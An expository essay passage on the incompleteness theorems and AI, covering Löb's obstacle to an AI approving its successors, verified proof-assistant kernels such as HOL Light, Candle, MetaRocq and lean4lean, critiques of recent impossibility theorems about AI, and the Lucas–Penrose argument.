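A designer who trusts T can add its soundness as new axioms. Let T₁ be T together with "if T proves S, then S" for every sentence S. If T is sound, all the new axioms are true, so T₁ is sound too. T₁ proves that T is consistent, but by the second theorem it can't prove its own consistency. A further theory T₂, which adds the soundness of T₁, can prove that, and so on. One can then combine T₁, T₂, T₃ and the rest into a single theory and start again from there, but no theory in the progression proves its own soundness. Turing studied such progressions in 1939, adding the consistency of each theory to the next, and in 1962 Solomon Feferman studied progressions that add soundness.

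The new axioms can prove important theorems. Goodstein's theorem says that the Goodstein sequence from every starting number n reaches 0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, but it can prove that for every n, it has a proof that the sequence from n reaches 0. One of Feferman's soundness axioms states that if Peano arithmetic has such a proof for every n, then the sequence reaches 0 for every n. Peano arithmetic with that axiom added therefore proves Goodstein's theorem.

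Turing showed that every true claim of the form "p never halts" has a proof somewhere in his progression, and Feferman showed the same for every true sentence of arithmetic in his. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the theories beyond T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on depend on how one describes the infinite list that comes before them. Turing wrote a description that lists the usual theories for as long as p keeps running, but refers to a later theory in the progression if p halts. A theory that adds the claim that every theory on the list is consistent proves that p never halts. But the description is legitimate only if p never halts, so a designer would already have to know the answer to trust the proof. No algorithm can pick out the legitimate descriptions.

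### Approving a successor

Suppose an AI system takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Its operators offer it a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, and the system must decide whether activating the successor is safe.

1. By analysing the successor's code, the system can prove that the successor takes an action only if T proves it safe.
2. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that every action the successor takes is safe.
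3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The system would therefore have to find a safety proof for every possible action in advance, even though the point of building a successor is that it can find good actions the old system can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver points out that the same difficulty arises when a machine considers changing its own code. The difficulty would affect the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its code only after it finds a proof that the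 change is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites this design as earlier work on self-improvement.

The obstacle affects only a system that requires a proof in its own theory. A person who already trusts T could approve the successor immediately, because it follows the same rule as the old system. Today's language models don't choose their actions by proving them safe, so the obstacle doesn't apply to them directly, though it would apply to an automated process that released each new model only after the current one had proved it safe.

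### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is not to let the successor act. Weaver suggests reducing it to a theorem-proving assistant that passes its proofs to the old system, which must check every proof and take every action itself. This adds little work for a proof checker, since checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, and Lean already checks proofs from AI provers this way. The arrangement may be too slow for a system that has to act quickly.

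Another solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. A system that uses T₁₀ can prove that T₉ is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after ten generations the successor uses T itself and can't approve a successor that also uses T.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without letting the theories fall below a chosen strength. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what is wrong with each. The first, Marcello's waterfall, leads to what *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system must press a button at least once, on any day it chooses. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press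 the button or prove that a later version will. It trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids this paradox. But in both waterfalls, a system can approve only a successor that differs slightly from itself. It can't approve an exact copy, so it would try to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

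The second construction, model polymorphism, also avoids the paradox and lets a system approve an exact copy of itself. But the system can trust the copy only about future decisions. Suppose a copy has just solved a difficult problem that the system now faces. The system can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, but it still can't adopt the copy's answer and has to solve the problem again. One commenter on *Vingean Reflection* thinks this restriction is right. If a system accepted that whatever it was about to do must be safe, anyone who could convince it that it was about to take some action could make it take that action. The workshop notes therefore require the copy to have worked out its answer independently.

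A system can have the same trouble with its own past work. Suppose it proves a lemma, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that the lemma has a proof in T, but Löb's theorem stops it from concluding that the lemma is true unless it finds the proof again. Weaver lets the system act on "there is a proof that this is safe" as if it were "this is safe", and do the same for "there is a proof that there is a proof", and so on. This solves the notebook problem but not the problem of successors, because the system can't establish how many layers of "there is a proof that" a successor's judgement will have. Practical proof assistants avoid the notebook problem by design. When Lean loads a library, its code treats the stored theorems as proved and doesn't require a proof that this is justified.

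Another option is to stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results, given their beliefs about what is likely, and ask when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities.

In Demski and colleagues' first result, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. If outcomes depend only on its behaviour and not on how it reasons, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the single calculation leaves no later decisions for the agent to trust.

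Their second result covers an agent that makes each decision separately, but it needs a further assumption. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. It would gain by modifying itself to press green every time. The second result assumes that the agent never gets into such a trap. Demski and colleagues call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. Even if the result held without this assumption, it would show only that the agent is content with its own judgement, which isn't evidence that its judgement is right.

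### What people can prove about a kernel

The makers of a proof assistant can avoid most of these difficulties, because they don't need the system to prove its own soundness. They can prove that the kernel's code follows its rules, so that it accepts a claim only if the theory has a proof of it. The second theorem doesn't rule this out even within the same theory, because such a proof doesn't show that the rules are sound. The makers can then use a stronger theory to prove that the rules are sound.

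John Harrison took this approach with HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has only about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), he used HOL Light to describe its own kernel and prove that the kernel's rules lead only to true conclusions. He wrote two versions of the proof to get around the second theorem. One uses HOL Light's full theory to prove that the theory without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The other adds an axiom asserting that larger sets exist, and proves that the full theory is consistent. Harrison left out the rules for introducing new definitions and verified a detailed model of the code rather than the code itself.

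Candle, a new implementation of HOL Light's logic that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, fills both gaps. Its correctness proof covers definitions and extends to the machine code that the processor runs. The proof uses a different proof assistant, HOL4, so a bug in HOL Light's kernel could not have let a faulty proof through. But the proof doesn't cover the original HOL Light, which is a separate program.

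MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a similar project for Rocq. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a checker for most of Rocq's theory and proved in Rocq that it accepts only what the rules allow. In a 2025 version they also proved that it accepts everything the rules allow. Their main assumption is that calculations with well-formed expressions always end. They could not prove this in Rocq, because it implies that Rocq's theory is consistent. The checker doesn't cover some of Rocq's features, including its module system, and Rocq's ordinary kernel is a different program.

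Carneiro proved that the theory of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, is consistent if ZFC extended with inaccessible cardinals is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the sets built below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean sorts its types into an infinite series of levels, but any one proof uses only finitely many, so a proof of `False` in Lean 3's theory would produce a contradiction in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean 4 changed the rules for some data types, so Carneiro's proof does not apply to it directly.

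Carneiro's checker lean4lean was meant to provide the other half, a proof that the code follows the rules. In 2024 it could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, but its verification was only partly done. While working on it, Carneiro found an error in his earlier proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. He still believes the result, and Lean's consistency doesn't depend on it, but the checker's correctness proof needs some form of the result. He had also not finished specifying the rules for Lean's data types. The Collatz fault of July 2026 was in lean4lean's code for those types. A finished proof against a correct specification would have exposed the fault, so the verification had evidently not covered that code.

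Proving one theory consistent in a stronger one is useful, even though the stronger theory is at least as likely to contain a contradiction, because the main worry is a fault in the checker rather than an inconsistency in set theory. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, while people found several faults in Lean's kernel in a single summer. A missing check or a badly designed rule would normally make the correctness proof fail, whatever stronger theory it used. The error that Carneiro found also shows why a machine should check these proofs.

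The second theorem also limits the soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, two of the kernels that accepted the rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If one of these kernels can accept everything that Lean's theory proves, and that theory is consistent, the kernel's soundness proof must use some assumption that Lean's theory can't prove. Only a kernel that accepts less than the whole of Lean can have a soundness proof without such an assumption.

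## What do recent impossibility theorems about AI add?

Some recent papers apply arguments like Gödel's and Turing's to AI systems. One proves that if a system never errs, and people assume it never errs, then it must fail at some task a person can solve. Another proves that a system that answers every question must sometimes be wrong, even on easy problems. Both theorems hold, but much of their apparent scope comes from strict definitions of ordinary words such as "trusted" and "sure". A third paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a safety policy, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem it proves.

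### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system that either answers a question or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if every answer it might give is right. In the terms used here, it is a sound checker that can decline.
- A group of people *trust* the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
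- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. The easiest case is a system A that always finishes and judges whether programs halt. Take this program, which contains its own text:

```
def dodge():
    if A(text_of_dodge) == "halts":
        while True:
            pass
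```

If A answered "halts", `dodge` would loop for ever and A would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer. `dodge` therefore halts as soon as A replies. Here, anyone can confirm this without trusting A, by running `dodge` and seeing it stop. A can't use that method, because running `dodge` means running A on `dodge` again.

The main theorem concerns whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. No single run can settle this. Let `godel` be a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and shows A judging P well-behaved, `godel` runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, `godel` halts immediately.

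1. Suppose A is accurate. Then `godel` runs P only if A has judged P well-behaved, so P halts and `godel` halts too. This covers every input, so `godel` is well-behaved.
2. Suppose some run of A judged `godel` itself well-behaved. Given its own text and the record of that run, `godel` would call itself on the same inputs, again and again, and never halt. A's judgement would be false, so an accurate A never makes it.

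Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that `godel` is well-behaved, but A can never output that conclusion. Because `godel` accepts a record of any possible run, the argument also applies to systems that use randomness.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating a program's snapshots as states, its steps as moves and its halting position as the goal. A planner that could always determine whether the goal is reachable could also determine whether the program halts.

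### What the person knows that the system doesn't

In the main theorem, the person's advantage comes only from being allowed to assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the person has proved only that if A is accurate, `godel` is well-behaved. A system that can reason about programs can also prove this conditional. But if A assumed its own accuracy and declared `godel` well-behaved, the declaration would be false, by step 2. Löb's theorem puts the same restriction on a theory that reasons about its own proofs.

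The theorem separates a system from anyone who trusts it from outside, and that outsider can be another machine. Let B be a program that declares `godel` well-behaved and otherwise repeats A's answers. If A is accurate, B is accurate too, and it solves the instance that A misses. But B misses a version of `godel` built from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about retraining A to handle its `godel` program.

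They also allow trust to rest on testing, in which case a "proof" that relies on it is only as reliable as the tests. Many mathematicians trusted Lean's kernel in July 2026, before its developers fixed the Collatz fault. Suppose A generates Lean proofs at random and judges a program well-behaved whenever the kernel accepts a proof of this. Because of the fault, some possible run of A would have certified `godel`, and `godel` would have run forever on the record of that run. A user who trusted A and concluded that `godel` halts on every input would have been wrong.

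The definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single instance. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. In some cases a designer would even want the system to miss the instance. One version of the theorem concerns a program that runs the system, A, to check whether the program is harmless, and does harm only if A outputs yes. An accurate A never outputs yes, so the program is harmless and A fails to recognise this, but a yes would have triggered the harm.

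The result for finite tasks is more surprising. Suppose a program asks A whether it will still be running after T steps. If A says yes, the program stops, and otherwise it loops forever. If A said yes with a few steps to spare, the program would stop before step T and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate and has to answer in slightly fewer than T steps, it must abstain. Someone who trusts A can therefore show in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within T steps. Anyone else could find this out by running the program for T steps. Trusting A replaces that long calculation with a short argument, just as a stronger theory can shorten a proof.

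Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that may err but are *calibrated*. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that calls the system many times to estimate whether it answers "halts" for that program more than half the time. The program runs forever if the estimate is above half and halts otherwise. A calibrated system that always finishes must abstain every time on this program, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

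Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one because it applies to each program separately. Under the usual definition, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A program without randomness either halts or doesn't, so a system that answered "halts" half the time would break Panigrahy and Sharan's rule whatever the program did. Their theorem doesn't rule out a forecaster whose 70% predictions about programs come true 70% of the time.

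### The consistent reasoning paradox

People usually give the same answer to a question however it is worded. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that a system can't always do this correctly if it also answers every question. In the paper's main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own rate of delivery per second. The question is how long to give each treatment to keep the total time as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose is right.

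The difficulty comes from how a question can state the rates. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a question describe a number by a program that takes n and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number. One program for 1/2 returns 1/2 every time, and another returns 1/2 − 10⁻ⁿ. Two questions are equivalent if they describe the same rates, and a system reasons consistently if it gives correct answers to equivalent questions.

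Suppose at least one of the two rates is always 1/2, so that they are equal in only one problem. If each problem has a single permitted wording, a program can answer all of them. It computes both rates more and more precisely until they differ, then chooses the faster treatment. This would run for ever if both rates were 1/2, but that problem has only one permitted wording, so the program can recognise it and return a stored answer.

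If every wording is permitted, no system that always answers is always right. Let A be such a system.

1. Write a question in which the programs for both rates contain A's code and run A on this same question.
2. Until A replies, both programs return 1/2.
3. If A recommends using only the second treatment, or nearly so, the second rate drops slightly below 1/2 from then on. If A recommends anything else, the first rate drops instead.
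4. The drop is small enough for the earlier values to count as approximations of the final rates.

A recommends the second treatment alone only if the first is faster, so its answer is wrong in either case. Bastounis and colleagues stress that they don't derive this from the halting problem, and that their questions are strictly easier. A doesn't need to determine whether the rates are equal, because every answer is right if they are. They are right, but their construction resembles `contrary` in Turing's proof, since the question contains the system and does the opposite of what the system predicts.

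They also prove that checking A's answers is harder than finding right ones. Suppose A recommends only the second treatment, and a reliable source says that using only the first is correct. A's answer is also right if the treatments' rates are equal, but wrong if the first treatment is slightly faster. A checker would have to tell these cases apart, and knowing that using only the first is correct doesn't help.

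Some right answers also have no proof in ZFC. One can build a question with such answers from programs that search for a ZFC proof that some particular answer to it is right. If they find one, they lower one of the rates to make that answer wrong. ZFC could verify this calculation, so it would prove the answer both right and wrong. If ZFC is consistent, they find no such proof, so the rates stay equal and every answer is right, but ZFC can't prove that any particular answer is right.

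### The "I don't know" function

A system that treats all wordings alike and never errs must sometimes decline to answer. In the treatment example, it can accept a time limit with the question and compute the rates until time runs out. If the computation shows that the rates differ, it returns the answer with a proof. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it answers every question that has a single right answer, but if the rates are equal, it declines at any limit.

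For a system that never errs, Bastounis and colleagues define an *"I don't know" function*. It equals 1 for each question the system answers given enough time, and 0 for each question on which it always declines. They show that this function is in a class called Σ₁, which means that the questions with value 1 are semi-decidable, like the theorems of a theory. A program can confirm every 1 by running the system with longer and longer time limits until it answers, but it cannot always confirm a 0.

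In the treatment example, no program can compute the whole function, because it would have to determine whether two programs describe the same number. A system designed to answer every question that has a single right answer must therefore stop after some time, with no way to tell whether more time would have helped. The same is true of the budgeted proof search described earlier, where the function is 1 for claims that the theory proves or refutes and 0 for undecided ones.

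Bastounis and colleagues write that modern AI lacks such a function. Hansen (2026), a co-author, calls it an "indeterminacy function" in the abstract of an April 2026 talk and claims that superintelligence will never be achievable without it. But any system that declines some questions already separates the questions it answers from those it doesn't. The hard part is making sure that every answer it gives is right. An AI prover that returns only theorems accepted by Lean, and otherwise declines, meets this condition to the extent that Lean is sound.

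### Can a system be "almost sure"?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that an artificial general intelligence can't be "almost sure" of an answer, because it is either certain or no better than a coin toss. The theorem behind this claim is narrower. If a checker that tosses coins has more than a 50% chance of judging A's answer correctly for every question in some set, then a checker without randomness can judge all of those answers correctly. The second checker tries every sequence of coin tosses, starting with the shortest, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each verdict. The verdict whose total passes 50% is correct.

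In the programming language MATLAB, the conversion adds at most 1,800 characters to the checker's code. It can greatly increase the running time, because if the original checker tosses 100 coins, the converted one has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of tosses to try.

The 50% here is the checker's chance of being right on each question, taken over its own coin tosses. A checker that is right on 99% of the questions people ask, and always wrong on the rest, can't be converted into a perfect one this way. Its users can still be almost sure of a verdict in the ordinary sense. Hansen writes that a superintelligence more than 50% sure can rewrite itself to become 100% certain, which is true only if "sure" refers to the theorem's chance of being right on each question.

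### How far the paradox reaches

Bastounis and colleagues say that the paradox applies to any artificial general intelligence and to basic problems in fields from healthcare to aviation. But the theorem depends on questions that describe numbers by arbitrary programs, and a hospital states its rates as decimals, which are trivial to compare.

The errors can also be harmless. Suppose one rate is 1/2 and the other is lower by 10⁻³⁰. Choosing the slower treatment adds about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ seconds to the total time. Bastounis and colleagues count this plan as wrong because it is very different from the best plan, but the patient cares about the total time, which is almost the same. A system could compute both rates to twenty decimal places and choose the treatment that looks faster. It would answer every question, in any wording, with a plan whose total time is within a billionth of a second of the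 best possible. The paradox is a real obstacle only if a tiny difference in the numbers changes which answers are acceptable.

A question built to defeat a particular system also has to contain that system's code. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that the question needs at most 3,300 more characters than the system, if both are written in MATLAB. They add that the question needs to contain only the system's code for basic arithmetic. But a language model may have no separate part for arithmetic, in which case the question would have to include all the model's parameters.

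They argue that a general intelligence must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of any length. But the person does that by skipping the rest of the string, and nobody could work out what a billion-line program does by scrolling to the end.

Bastounis and colleagues also show two chatbots from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, answering one treatment question correctly and another incorrectly. The researchers didn't build these questions from the chatbots' own code, so the mistakes illustrate the paradox but aren't evidence for it.

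As they point out, the halting problem already implies that any chatbot that answers every question about programs must sometimes be wrong. They also prove that such errors are unavoidable even for problems that a program can solve when each has a fixed wording. This is a real mathematical result, but designers already had good reason to let a checker decline to answer.

### Complexity and policy compliance

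*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that some safe behaviour contains too much information for a verifier to certify. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself, so its complexity is about a million bits.

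Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and the policy as a single string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The verifier is a sound theory T, which certifies x if it proves P(x). He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least some fixed share of all strings of that length. Some compliant strings must then be about as complex as they are long, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

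His theorem is that, for every large enough n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Suppose T proved one for n = 1,000,000. A program could search T's proofs for the first such statement and print the x in it. The program contains T's axioms, a proof checker and the number n. If that takes 10,000 bits, x's complexity is at most about 10,000. But T is sound and has proved that x's complexity is above 1,000,000, which is a contradiction. Without P(x), this is a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

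Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. But to certify x, the verifier only has to prove P(x). The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, only that T can't prove that x is complex.

The mistake is obvious when a policy permits everything. Every case then complies and the theorem is still true, but the verifier can certify any case, however complex, with a one-line proof.

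The conclusion also fails for realistic policies. Suppose a car must never exceed 50 km/h, and x contains a million speed readings with unpredictable final digits. The string is complex, but a checker can compare each reading with 50. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic has a formula for each decidable property, and it proves the formula for everything that has the property and refutes it for everything that doesn't. If the theory is sound, it can also prove every true instance of a semi-decidable property.

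Hasan's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, which he neither states nor uses in his proof, that compliance is not even semi-decidable. This would hold for a policy that a program written by the AI system must never delete a file, whatever its input. Some programs comply even though the theory can't prove that they do, but this follows from Gödel's theorem and doesn't require the programs to be complex. The 215-state machine described earlier is tiny, yet ZFC can't settle whether it halts.

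The paper recommends attaching a proof to each output, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This can be a good design, but it doesn't avoid the supposed limit. Hasan already counts a case as certified if a proof exists, so the uncertified cases have no proof to attach.

### Do minds exceed machines?

Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether Gödel's theorem shows that people can do something machines can't. J. R. Lucas defended this view in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose did so in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The basic argument goes like this:

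1. Suppose a machine M can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a person can prove.
2. M has a Gödel sentence, which M can't prove if it is consistent.
3. The person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can prove something that M can't, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 is the weak point, as Hilary Putnam argued in 1960. A person can prove only that if M is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. M can prove this too, if it has enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the person has to know that M is consistent. If M matched everything a mathematician can prove, it might be too complicated for anyone to know that it is consistent.

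Lucas replied that anyone who offers M as a model of the mind must accept that M is consistent. An inconsistent machine would prove every sentence, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the claims. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who says that M models an ideal mathematician. But Lucas is then relying only on his opponent's claim that M is consistent, and experts can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

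In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid the problem. Suppose, he argued, I found out that I am the machine M. I trust my own reasoning, so I would conclude that M is sound, and that it would stay sound if the fact that I am M were added to it. I could then assert the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system, which the system can't prove, even though it should be able to prove everything I can. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the assumption that I know my own reasoning is sound causes the contradiction, and that the contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine. Löb's theorem supports him, because a reasoner who meets its conditions and accepts "if I can prove S, then S" for every sentence S can prove everything.

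C. H. Whiteley made the same point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't make them better at logic than Lucas.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, saying that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. Lucas and Penrose may be right that minds aren't machines, but the theorem doesn't settle which alternative is true.

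Panigrahy and Sharan state that they aren't trying to revive the argument. They supply the missing premise by defining trust in A as the assumption that A is accurate. This makes their proof valid, but it also means the theorem doesn't show whether people have any special insight.

### Franzén's warnings

The logician Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) examines many misuses of the incompleteness theorems, such as arguments that the Bible or a country's constitution must be incomplete. Franzén objects that the theorems apply only to formal systems that include some arithmetic, and that these texts aren't formal systems. Even if a theory qualifies, the first theorem guarantees only that it leaves some sentence of arithmetic undecided. A theory of physics could leave such a sentence undecided and still answer every question about physics.

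He also argues that the second theorem gives us no reason to doubt ordinary mathematics. Someone who doubted that Peano arithmetic was consistent would not be reassured by a consistency proof in Peano arithmetic itself, so the absence of such a proof is no reason to doubt it.

He also rejects the claim that a theory can't prove anything more complex than its own axioms, which is a popular reading of Chaitin's theorem and close to Hasan's conclusion. The very short axiom "for every x, x = x" is a counterexample, because it implies "n = n" for every number n, including numbers whose digits are as complex as the record of a million coin tosses.
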